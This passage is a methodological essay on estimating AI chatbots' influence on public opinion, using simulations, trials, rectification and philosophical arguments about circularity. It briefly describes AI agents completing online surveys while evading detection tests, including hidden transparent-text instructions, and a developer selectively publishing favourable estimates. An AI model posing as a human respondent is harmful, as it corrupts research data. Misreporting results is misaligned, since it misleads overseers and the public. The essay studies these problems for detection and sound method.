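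Kim and Lee then checked their predictions against polls by other organisations, in years when the General Social Survey had not asked the question. The average error was 12 points, but the General Social Survey and the other polls differed by 11 points on average even when they asked matching questions in the same year. A researcher who took the real level of support from one pollster and built the baseline from another's data could easily mistake the difference between pollsters for the effect of AI.

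A retrodiction to test the baseline would apply the whole method to a period when chatbots' true effect was zero, such as 2018 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Any effect it found would be an error. If the effects it found on ten different questions ranged from −6 to +7 points, an estimated effect of five points in 2026 would mean little. If they were all between −1 and +1, the same estimate would be much more convincing.

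This test shows how well a method predicts public opinion over four years without chatbots, but not how well it removes the influence of chatbots from its estimates for the years that followed. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, warns researchers not to assume that good performance on one task will carry over to another, or that past performance will continue.

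### Practising on another event

Researchers can also test the method on an event whose effects they know. They take a model whose training text ends before the event, describe the event in the prompt, and ask what people would think with and without it. The GPT-3 study of the pandemic was a test of this kind.

Tests on past events can usually check only half of the comparison, because surveys show what people thought after the event but not what they would have thought without it. To check both halves, researchers need an event that reached some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. For example, a new television station's signal might reach one valley but be blocked from the next by a mountain. A model trained only on text from before the station opened could predict opinion in both valleys, and researchers could compare the predicted difference with the difference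 found in surveys.

An experiment that takes a technology away would be even closer to what the baseline requires. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) reports on a study in which deactivating Facebook or Instagram had effects close to zero on the mood of people who agreed to do it. A simulation that predicted much happier people would have failed this test. The study measured emotions, not political opinions, but researchers could run a similar one with policy questions and record the simulation's predictions before anyone saw the results.

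One correct prediction is weak evidence, because a coin toss would get the direction of an effect right half the time. The chance of guessing five directions in a row correctly is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. That calculation only works if researchers choose the five events in advance and report the failures too. Even a good record on events such as a pandemic or the arrival of a television station might not carry over to chatbots, because chatbots can argue with each person individually.

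### Comparing people with more and less AI

Researchers can measure part of AI's influence directly by giving chatbots to some people and not to others. Large trials are feasible. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment on chatbot conversations with more than 12,000 French adults. The experiment was about loneliness, but researchers could ask about basic income in a similar trial.

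Taking chatbots away from people who already use them is harder, because few people may agree to it. Of the 10.6 million Facebook users invited to the study of social media, about 43,000 (0.4%) were willing to deactivate their accounts and completed the enrolment survey. Volunteers may also differ from everyone else, because people who couldn't imagine working without a chatbot would probably not sign up, and they may be the people it has influenced most.

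Governments sometimes restrict access for everyone. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, while people in France could still use it. Researchers can compare the changes in the two countries, so that a lasting difference between them doesn't matter. Suppose support for basic income had risen from 50% to 51% in Italy during the ban and from 48% to 50% in France. Then:

effect of the ban = (51 − 50) − (50 − 48) = −1

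Here, losing ChatGPT would have lowered support by one point, assuming support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. But four weeks is a short time, and a ban cannot remove ideas people have already picked up. Some Italians could also have switched to another chatbot.

Where there is no ban, researchers could follow the same people from before 2022 and see whether heavy chatbot users changed their opinions more than people who hardly use chatbots. This is better than comparing the two groups once, because it accounts for differences that existed before ChatGPT. But the two groups' opinions may have been changing at different rates anyway. If heavy users tend to be young graduates, anything else that influenced young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of chatbots.

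All these comparisons miss effects that pass from one person to another. Suppose a trial takes chatbots away from a random group for several years. Support for basic income is then 54% in that group and 57% among everyone else, so the trial measures an effect of three points. But suppose chatbots also raised support in the group without them by two points, through friends and news articles. Then support would be 52% in a world without AI, and AI's full effect is five points. The trial misses two of those points because the indirect influence raised support in both groups.

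An experiment that took chatbots away from whole towns would capture some of the influence between neighbours, but not the effects of national news or fears about jobs. Spillover can also hide an effect completely. If everyone reads the same chatbot-written article and it changes users' and non-users' minds equally, comparing the two groups will not reveal its effect.

A trial is still a good test for a simulation, because the researcher can simulate the trial itself, in which a few people lose their chatbots and everyone around them keeps theirs. If the simulation also produces a difference of about three points, that supports the way it models direct use. The other two points would still depend on how it models influence between people, which the trial did not measure.

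### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Pollsters who can interview a small number of people have a better option, called *rectification*. They simulate a large population, interview a small sample of real people, and simulate those same people too. The difference between the real and simulated answers in the small sample gives a correction for the large population:

corrected estimate = S + (H − T)

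S is the average simulated answer for the whole population, H is the average real answer in the small sample, and T is the average simulated answer for the people in that sample. Suppose the simulation puts national support for basic income at 60%. In the small sample, 55% of people say yes, but the model predicted 62%, an overestimate of seven points. The corrected estimate is:

60 + (55 − 62) = 53%

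The formula works even if the model is badly biased, provided that the small sample is representative. But if the model's errors vary a lot from person to person, the correction will be imprecise. Statisticians can reduce this problem by giving the simulated answers a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = wS + (H − wT)

With w = 1, this is the plain formula. With w = 0, the simulation plays no part and the estimate is just the 55% from the human sample. With w = 0.2, the result is:

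(0.2 × 60) + (55 − 0.2 × 62) = 54.6%

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on three American survey questions, about how much people eat, whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions. They tried four ways of simulating respondents and corrected each with real answers from 100 people.

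Without correction, the average error ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. Using people's food intake from an earlier day for the first question, and random answers for the other two, had an average error of 24%, so all four kinds of simulation did worse than these crude substitutes. After correction with the best weights, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%. (These are percentages of the true value, not percentage points. An error of 5% on an average score of 3 is 0.15.)

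Most of this improvement came from the human answers. The plain formula was less precise than ignoring the model, by about as much as losing 32 to 43 of the 100 people. The best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3 across the three questions. With those weights, adding the simulation improved precision as much as surveying one to seven more people on average, and 14 in the best case. Krsteski and colleagues also found, in a test on the diet survey, that the correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but increased it for women.

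Rectification cannot work the same way for a world without AI, because nobody can interview anyone from it. A researcher has to leave out H, which accounted for most of the accuracy in the experiments.

The researcher could instead borrow a correction from before ChatGPT. Suppose the simulation overestimated support by seven points in a 2022 survey and now gives 60% for a 2026 without chatbots. Subtracting seven gives a baseline of 53%, and real support is 57%, so AI appears to have raised support by four points. This assumes that the error has stayed the same:

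| Simulation's true overestimate for the world without chatbots | True baseline | AI's true effect | Effect after subtracting seven points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 57% | 0 points | +4 points |
| 7 points | 53% | +4 points | +4 points |
| 11 points | 49% | +8 points | +4 points |

The estimate is four points in every row, and no later survey can show which row is right. The researcher can check how stable the error has been by measuring it in, say, 2014, 2018 and 2022. Here too, the model's training text should end before each survey. If that text includes the 2022 results, the model may reproduce them accurately, which would make the borrowed correction too small.

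Correcting the simulation with the error measured today, rather than the error from 2022, avoids the four-year gap but assumes that the simulation is equally wrong with and without chatbots. If the two corrections gave similar baselines, that would be mildly reassuring, though the assumptions behind them could both fail in the same direction.

### Are AI's effects larger than the errors?

An imperfect method can still detect an effect much larger than its errors, so it matters how far AI moves opinion. The largest effects come from conversations in which a chatbot openly argues for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with GPT-4o moved British adults about 41% further than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The extra movement was about three to four points on a 0–100 agreement scale, which implies a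 total effect of about ten points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour.

AI can influence people without talking to them about politics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The paper found that people's opinions moved towards the assistant's side, and Scientific American reports that this happened even to people who did not use the suggestions. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions,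 Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

More ordinary use of chatbots has had much smaller effects. Velez and colleagues tested whether the effect was stronger among people who were more likely to raise subjects connected with basic income. These people had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those least likely to raise them, but their opinions moved no further. A brief mention of basic income in a chat about household budgets may not be very persuasive. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

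The table sets some of these effects beside errors in simulating or measuring opinion:

| Effect or error | Size |
|---|---|
| *Effects of AI* | |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income | 1 point |
| One persuasive conversation, British adults | About 10 points on a 0–100 agreement scale |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 21 points |
| *Errors* | |
| Predicting support in a year after the last known survey | 4.9 points on average |
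| Language models' estimates for two common political questions | 4 to 23 points |
| The same estimates for major demographic groups | About 8 points on average |
| Difference between human polls on matching questions | 11 points on average |

The figures for the two political questions come from Verasight's tests, reported in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The scales differ, so the table allows only a rough comparison. A simulation might detect the effect of an openly persuasive conversation on the people who had one. The effect on the whole public is probably much smaller, because most people do not have such conversations.

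A rough calculation shows how much smaller. About 49% of American adults have used a chatbot. Suppose each of them had one openly persuasive conversation in favour of basic income, with an effect of 21 points, and that 40% of the effect remained a month later, as in the British study. The effect on national support would be:

0.49 × 21 × 0.4 ≈ 4 points

If only one user in ten had that conversation, the effect would be 0.4 points. Even this may be too high, because ordinary chatbots do not all argue for the same side. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that, in a week of September 2026, only 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But the calculation leaves out repeated conversations, people persuading one another, and worries about losing work to AI. A five-point shift is possible,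 but many real shifts are probably smaller.

Subtracting one simulation from another cancels any error they share. If each simulation has a typical error of five points and the correlation between their errors is r, the typical error in the difference is:

5 × √(2 × (1 − r))

If the two simulations' errors are unrelated (r = 0), the error in the difference between them is 7.1 points, larger than the error in either simulation alone. With r = 0.9, it falls to 2.2 points, small enough to detect a five-point shift. Detecting a one-point shift would require an error of half a point, and so r = 0.995. Researchers could estimate r from rehearsals on events that reached only some people, but they would have to assume that r is the same for chatbots.

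Simulating more people would not remove the model's bias. A million simulated respondents would make the sampling error tiny, so the estimate would look far more precise than it was. When Krsteski and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for uncorrected simulations, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

### When AI answers the survey

These checks assume that real people answered the surveys used for comparison, which is becoming a less safe assumption for online surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), an AI agent completed surveys and passed the usual tests for careless or fake respondents.

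Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents answering surveys on seven platforms. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person and kept five that almost everyone passed but that commercial AI agents often failed. One test measured whether typing was unnaturally fast or regular. Another hid instructions in transparent text, which a person would not see but an AI agent would process. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

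Some of those respondents may have been real people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss people who get help from a chatbot and type the answer themselves. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted while answering an open question. This does not prove that they used AI, but it suggests that people may not be writing their own answers even when automated agents are rare.

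Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings of an existential threat are overstated and confuse different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, though the low rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific is consistent with their view for that platform. Zhang and colleagues also had an expert with full knowledge of their tests build an agent, and it escaped detection. But the agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1, so using it would lose money at those prices.

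Even a modest share of AI answers could distort an estimate of AI's influence. Suppose real support for basic income is 57%, but AI agents complete 10% of the surveys and say yes 70% of the time. The measured level would be:

(0.90 × 57) + (0.10 × 70) = 58.3%

If AI wrote 41% of the answers, the survey result would be 62.3%. A researcher comparing this with a baseline of 52% would conclude that chatbots had changed public opinion by ten points, but about half of the difference would come from chatbots answering the survey.

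AI-completed answers can also make a simulation look accurate. If a researcher tests a model against a survey that similar models helped complete, the simulated answers will tend to match the supposedly human ones. Rectification would then make a smaller correction, even if the simulation was badly wrong about real people.

Surveys that choose their own respondents are less exposed to AI-completed answers. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the Pew Research Center, compares the payoffs from cheating in the center's *Q&A*. On sites where anyone can sign up, someone with five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month if each account completed 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey. Pew instead selects home addresses at random and invites people by post. Each person has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and gets an average of $11 for each, so cheating would bring in about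 $22 a month. Some panel members could still ask a chatbot for help, but nobody could run hundreds of fake accounts. *Public opinion trends in American society* points out that face-to-face interviews make AI-completed answers almost impossible. These more expensive surveys are therefore better suited to measuring today's opinion and testing simulations.

### Direction, rough size or exact level

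The easiest claim to support is that AI has moved opinion in a particular direction. For a single question, the estimated shift would have to be clearly larger than the false shifts the method produces for periods before chatbots. Human trials should also find a shift in the same direction. A five-point shift might be large enough if the errors in the two simulated worlds were very similar, but a one-point shift almost certainly would not be.

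A claim about many questions could pass a check more easily than a claim about one. Suppose researchers estimate AI's effect on 200 questions and find that opinion usually moved towards the answers chatbots tend to give. If each estimate has a typical error of five points and the errors are independent, the typical error in the average is 5 / √200, or about 0.35 points. But simulations often err in the same direction on related questions, so averaging would reduce the error by less than this. Researchers could measure this shared error by testing the simulation on the same 200 questions for the years before ChatGPT.

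The rough size of AI's effect on opinion is harder to check. Trials could support a claim that using chatbots directly has moved opinion by, say, two to four points, particularly if a simulation predicted the trial results in advance. An estimate that also included influence spreading from person to person would need a wider range, because no trial includes a society without chatbots.

No available check could distinguish a baseline of 52% from one of 49% or 55%. Retrodiction only tests forecasts for years that actually happened, trials miss much of how people influence each other, and rectification needs answers from people nobody can interview. A well-tested estimate could therefore warn of a large shift in opinion, but it would be too imprecise to use as a training target.

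## Is it viciously circular to ask an AI what people would think without AI?

Retrodictions and trials can catch many of a simulation's errors, but one kind needs separate treatment because it grows with what the researcher is trying to measure.

If chatbots have changed what people think, they have also changed what people write, including the text developers use to train language models. A researcher who asks a current model what people would think without AI is then relying on training text that AI has already influenced. The error will be small if that influence is small, but then there is little to discover. If the influence is large, the model has probably learned much of it and may put the baseline close to present-day opinion, which would make the method least accurate when the answer matters most.

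The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest. He would say yes either way. This kind of circular reasoning is *vicious*, meaning that it adds no support for its conclusion.

### Four ways to depend on AI

The most obvious dependence is on text, surveys and interviews that AI has already influenced.

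Post-training builds the developer's choices into a model, which can make a simulated public more even-handed than the real one. Researchers have only begun to measure this effect in simulated polls. According to Ku and colleagues, no earlier study had systematically given the same survey to ordinary models and to "abliterated" copies, altered to remove their trained tendency to refuse requests.

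Researchers may also use another AI to judge the simulated answers, and the judge can share the simulator's biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour. AI judges' ratings tended to match the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A researcher who used only AI judges would have thought the self-descriptions were accurate. Adding more AI judges would not have exposed the mistake, because they had the same bias.

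Finally, the company whose chatbot may have changed public opinion may also run the simulation and decide what to publish.

A project can have some of these dependencies without the others. A university that trained its own base model on old text and had people read the answers would avoid most of them, while a company that asked its own chatbot for the baseline and had the same chatbot grade the reply would have all four.

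### Epistemic circularity

A rule against ever using a source of belief to check itself would be too strict. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. Suppose a woman sees a goldfinch outside her window. Her husband can confirm it by looking, but he relies on his own senses. A photograph doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to look at it. Even if they checked thousands of sightings and found 97% correct, they would have used their senses for every check.

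Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. It differs from logical circularity, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. The claim that the senses are reliable appears nowhere in the record of sightings, but anyone who compiles the record acts as if it is true. Alston argues that the record can still justify trust in the senses, as long as people can be justified in believing that they see a goldfinch without first proving that their eyes work. It cannot persuade someone who doubts the senses, because that person would doubt every entry. Alston later acknowledged that if a crystal ball is reliable, its own record could likewise be used to show that it is.

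This defence of the senses does not carry over well to language models. Alston was discussing *basic* sources, which nobody can show to be reliable without using them. People can't do without their senses, but instead of using a language model they can interview someone or read a newspaper from 2021.

Chatbots may have changed what people think and write, and that possibility is also a specific reason to doubt a model's account of what people would think without chatbots. More answers from the model won't remove that doubt. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone with reason to think their colour vision is faulty can't restore their confidence by looking at more colours.

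The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in 2000. Roxanne has never tested the fuel gauge in her car. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She does this every day, and concludes from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable. The gauge happens to be reliable, but she hasn't learned this, because a broken gauge would have had the same perfect record. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*.

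Vogel used the example against *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because every step Roxanne takes seems justified under that theory. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. But requiring them to know this first creates a different problem. To show that a source is reliable, people need to know that some of its results are true, and they can learn that only from a source whose reliability they would also have to show.

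Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that Roxanne's mistake is to run a *no-lose investigation*. She starts with no justification for trusting the gauge, and she can tell in advance that her procedure might support its reliability but could never count against it. Titelbaum appeals to an old principle: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." If Roxanne used a dipstick, she could find the tank half empty when the gauge read "full", so a match would be evidence that the gauge is reliable.

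A researcher would make Roxanne's mistake by asking a model for the baseline and then asking the same model whether the figure was plausible.

### Testing an instrument without knowing the right answer

Scientists sometimes face a similar problem when they build an instrument to detect something new. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars were picking up about seven bursts a day of gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. Six other experiments found none, but Weber objected to all six, and some of his critics objected to five, according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides about the sociologist Harry Collins's account.

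Collins called the difficulty the *experimenter's regress*. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, but they can't tell whether a detector is good without knowing whether it should be finding waves. Recht raises a similar question about Pew's finding that synthetic and human samples gave different answers, asking which was right, since the human answers came from an online panel that might have its own faults.

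Weber's critics tested their bars by sending electrostatic pulses of known strength into them, and persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors appeared at least as sensitive as Weber's. But Collins points out that Weber could have rejected the test by arguing that a pulse does not affect a bar as a gravitational wave would. One physicist did object that a pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a wave acts on all of it. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) explains the philosopher Allan Franklin's reply to Collins, that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how physicists interpret them.

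Both points apply to the baseline. Testing a simulation on the pandemic is like sending a pulse into the bar, because researchers know roughly what the answer should be. If the simulation fails, it has a problem, and researchers can't blame their ignorance of the baseline. If it passes, it might still fail on chatbots, which influence people differently. Gravitational-wave physicists eventually got a detection that almost everyone accepted. Collins (2016) observes in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that they can now judge later experiments by their results. Researchers can never judge simulations of the baseline that way, because nobody will ever observe it.

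The history of the thermometer is more encouraging. Early thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagreed in between. When mercury showed 50°C, alcohol showed 44°C and water 26°C, according to figures from Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* given in a set of NYU lecture notes. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, scientists seemed to need the accurate thermometer they were trying to build.

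Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the nineteenth-century physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress anyway. Regnault compared thermometers of the same type that differed in some detail. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. This did not prove that air thermometers were correct, but it was a good reason to prefer them. Chang calls the wider process *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and then use what they learned to correct the standard.

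Ye and colleagues' tests of small design changes apply much the same idea to simulations. But a thermometer responds to the temperature around it, so each new experiment can reveal an error. A simulated baseline doesn't respond to the world it describes, so experiments can't reveal its errors in the same way. Researchers can iteratively improve their simulations of trials and past surveys, but they have to assume that the improvements carry over to the baseline.

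Using AI to study AI's influence is viciously circular only when no check can expose the simulation's errors independently of that influence. A second chatbot trained on similar text is a poor check because AI's influence could lead it to the same wrong answer. A randomised trial is a better check because its result doesn't depend on what the simulation learned.

### How much influence has the simulation absorbed?

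A small equation shows what a researcher could miss. As before, B is the baseline and s is the shift that AI has caused, so observed opinion is B + s. Let r be the share of that shift that the simulator has absorbed, and e its error from all other causes. Then:

simulated baseline = B + rs + e

Subtracting this from observed opinion gives the estimated influence:

(B + s) − (B + rs + e) = (1 − r)s − e

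Suppose that 50% of people would support some policy without AI and that 56% support it now, so s is 6. If there is no other error, the results are:

| Share absorbed (r) | Simulated baseline | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 53% | 3 points |
| 0.8 | 54.8% | 1.2 points |
| 1 | 56% | 0 points |

When r is 1, AI's influence is invisible however large it is. A shift of 30 points would also give an estimate of zero.

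We can't tell from the estimate alone which case applies. A result of 1.2 points could mean that AI moved opinion by 1.2 points and the simulator absorbed none of it, or that AI moved opinion by 12 points and the simulator absorbed 90%. Other errors can even make AI appear to have lowered support when it raised it. For example, with s = 6, r = 0.8 and e = 3, the estimate is −1.8.

If r is between 0 and 1 and e is small, the method can only understate AI's influence, so finding a shift would be more informative than finding none. But r could also be negative, because simulated people often react too strongly to experiments. A model told to imagine a world without chatbots might remove more influence than chatbots had.

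Researchers could estimate r from cases in which they know the true shift. Suppose trials find that chatbots moved opinion by 2, 5 and 10 points on three subjects, and a simulation of the same trials gives shifts of −0.6, 0 and 1. Each extra point of true shift adds 0.2 points to the simulated shift, so 1 − r is 0.2 and r is 0.8. The remaining error, e, is 1 point. Researchers could then use these values to correct the simulation's other estimates.

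This assumes that r and e are similar for every subject, which is doubtful. It also relies on trials of direct chatbot use, while much of AI's influence may come through friends, news and worries about work. Like Weber's electrostatic pulse, the known shift is only a substitute for the one the researcher wants to measure. But researchers can at least test the simulation against the trial's results.

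### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If a researcher asks several companies' models for the baseline and they agree, their answer could still be wrong. In the equation, B and s are the same for every model, so any difference between two models' baselines comes from r and e. Three models with the same r and no other error will agree whether r is 0 or 0.8, but at 0.8 they will all give 54.8% when the true baseline is 50%.

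Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading models from different providers were each right 91% to 93% of the time when judging other models' answers. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

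A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of c, then:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391, so:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In one test, two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information linked the two models.

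*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models and found that choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. On a measure that used the models' internal activity, pairing different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another measure that share rose slightly.

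Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors that a researcher could detect without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, each model's answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

Absorbed influence would usually look like the consistent error. A model could put support at 56% with chatbots and either 54.8% or 50% without them, and it would not contradict itself in either case. Checking for contradictions could expose a careless simulation, but it would not reveal r.

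These experiments mostly concern facts and forecasts, so the correlations could differ for simulated opinion. The experiments are still a good reason not to count each model's answer as separate evidence. It would be more informative to include a model trained on different text, such as one with a 2022 cutoff, in the comparison.

### Which dependences does each technique remove?

No technique for estimating the baseline removes all four dependences:

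| Technique | Influenced text or people | Post-training | AI judges | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct a current model | Remains | Remains | Avoidable | Remains if the developer controls the model |
| Train a model on old text | Mostly removed | Removed by using the base model | Avoidable | Removed if outsiders train it |
| Run a society forward | Remains if agents use a current model | Remains if agents use an assistant | Avoidable, but costly for long conversations | Depends on who designs it |
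| Check against real people | Remains in people | Removed from the human data | Avoidable | Removed if outsiders run the check |

An instruction is the weakest of the four because it doesn't change what the model has learned, and models often follow cutoffs imperfectly. Asking the question differently might change r, but the researcher couldn't tell from the answers whether r had gone up or down.

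Training the model only on text from before November 2022 is the most direct way to reduce r. But some later text may leak in, and the model still needs information about the next four years. If the researcher takes that information from today's news, it brings back some of AI's influence.

In a forward simulation, a small bias can return much of the influence. Suppose the agents use a current model, which pulls their opinions a fifth of the way towards present-day opinion each year. After four years, the share of AI's influence that has returned is:

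1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

Even the simulation without chatbots would therefore end with an r of about 0.59. Running the agents on a model with a 2022 cutoff would help, as long as the designer also kept AI's effects out of the news the agents read.

A randomised trial can measure AI's influence even if the participants have already read AI-written text, because it compares two groups that differ only in how much AI they use. Drug trials can likewise include people who already take other medicines. Trials are therefore the closest thing to an independent check on the model's answers, although they measure only part of AI's influence.

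The techniques are more useful together. Researchers could have an old-text model and a current model predict the same trial before it ends. The old-text model might fail because it has too little information about the present, and the current one because AI has influenced the text it was trained on. If both predicted the result well, that would be better evidence than agreement between two current chatbots.

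### The developer's interest in the answer

A company that estimates its own influence on public opinion can benefit from a small estimate, which would help it answer accusations of manipulation, or from a large one, which could help it set aside views it dislikes. If 70% of people wanted strict rules for AI and the simulated baseline was 55%, the company could argue that much of the demand was a side effect of AI and not what people would really want.

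The company can get the answer it prefers without falsifying anything, because it has to choose a model, a prompt, a set of respondents and a way to weight them, and several choices may be reasonable. Suppose it tries ten combinations whose errors are independent, with a typical size of five points. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 7.7 points below the true shift. If the true shift is six points, the lowest estimate will average about −1.7, and by publishing only that one, the company could say that AI had slightly lowered support.

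Publishing all ten estimates would show how much they varied, but it would not remove a bias they shared. If the company's post-training had taught the model that chatbots rarely change people's minds, every combination might show a small shift.

In a story by Titelbaum, a king wants to know whether a jester named Giacomo is really a ladies' man, so he orders him to tell the court about his conquests. If Giacomo has had none, he must make up convincing ones. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are all true, because he would have heard similar ones either way. A company likewise learns nothing from testing a model if it trains the model, chooses the test and knows that the model will pass.

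Outsiders can reduce this problem by choosing the questions and running the simulation on several companies' models as well as one they trained themselves. They should also run the human trials, since a company that controls both the simulation and the trial can adjust either one until the two match. Outsiders may have their own interests, as survey companies do, and a campaign group may want to find a large effect. Several groups with opposing interests would be better than one supposedly neutral group, especially if they all had to publish their methods.

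### When the estimate changes opinion

*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that AI can blur the distinction between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. A published baseline could do this even if the researchers didn't mean to influence anyone. People who read that, without AI, most of the public would support a policy might decide that support was the more natural or authentic view. Others might resent the suggestion that a chatbot had changed their minds and hold their opinions more firmly.

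In the earlier example, 50% of people would support the policy without AI and 56% support it now. If a faulty simulation puts the baseline at 60%, AI will appear to have lowered support by four points, when it has really raised it by six. If news of the published estimate then moves public opinion a quarter of the way towards 60%, real support rises from 56% to 57%.

The true baseline is still 50%, because a world without chatbots would not contain the published estimate. AI's influence has therefore grown from six points to seven. But the gap between real opinion and the simulated baseline has fallen from four points to three, so anyone who trusted the simulation would think AI's influence was declining.

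The estimate can also end up in the training text of later models. A new model might then give 60% because it has learned the published figure, and its agreement with the old model would look like a successful replication. If many simulated results entered the record this way, public opinion research could lose what *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* calls its "anchor" to real people.

Researchers and developers can interrupt part of this loop. Researchers can survey the public before publishing an estimate, and developers can keep published estimates out of later training text. Researchers can also measure the effect of publication by showing the estimate to a random half of a sample and comparing that half's opinions with the other half's. The difference would show how much the estimate changes opinion in the short term, but it would miss the effect of months of news coverage.

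### Are human experts any better?

Defenders of simulation can reply that AI influences historians and pollsters too. They read articles written with AI, and many of them use chatbots at work. If AI's influence disqualifies a language model, it seems to disqualify them as well.

Spiro looked for this kind of influence among human forecasters on Metaculus by comparing the community's predictions on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The predictions moved towards the answers that language models later gave, but this was because the later predictions and the models' answers were both closer to what happened. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

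This is weak evidence that people are unaffected. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The second set of predictions also came from early 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only a few months.

Spiro also found that the models' errors varied by subject in a similar way to the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT. This result is tentative because it covers only five subject areas, but it suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. In the equation, a bias that people had before chatbots belongs in e, not r. Removing AI-written text from a model's training data would not correct that bias, and human experts might share it.

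Nobody offers a completely independent view, as the reply says, but people differ more than models do, and what matters is how much experts' errors overlap with one another and with the model's. In the formula for independent votes, c is the correlation between judges' errors, and adding judges brings the total closer to 1/c but never above it. If the correlation between human errors is 0.2, even a very large group counts as at most five independent votes. At 0.77, the correlation Spiro found between models, the limit is 1.3.

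People can also consult evidence that chatbots could not have changed, such as a survey from 2021 or an interview recorded before ChatGPT existed. A model can use the same documents, but it interprets them using what it has learned since. A historian does too, but other historians, some of whom may never have used a chatbot, can read the documents and challenge the interpretation.

People also find it difficult to imagine four years of history without chatbots, so even a confident historian's estimate of the baseline could be badly wrong. Researchers could compare historians, pollsters and language models by asking them all to predict the result of the same trial before it ends.
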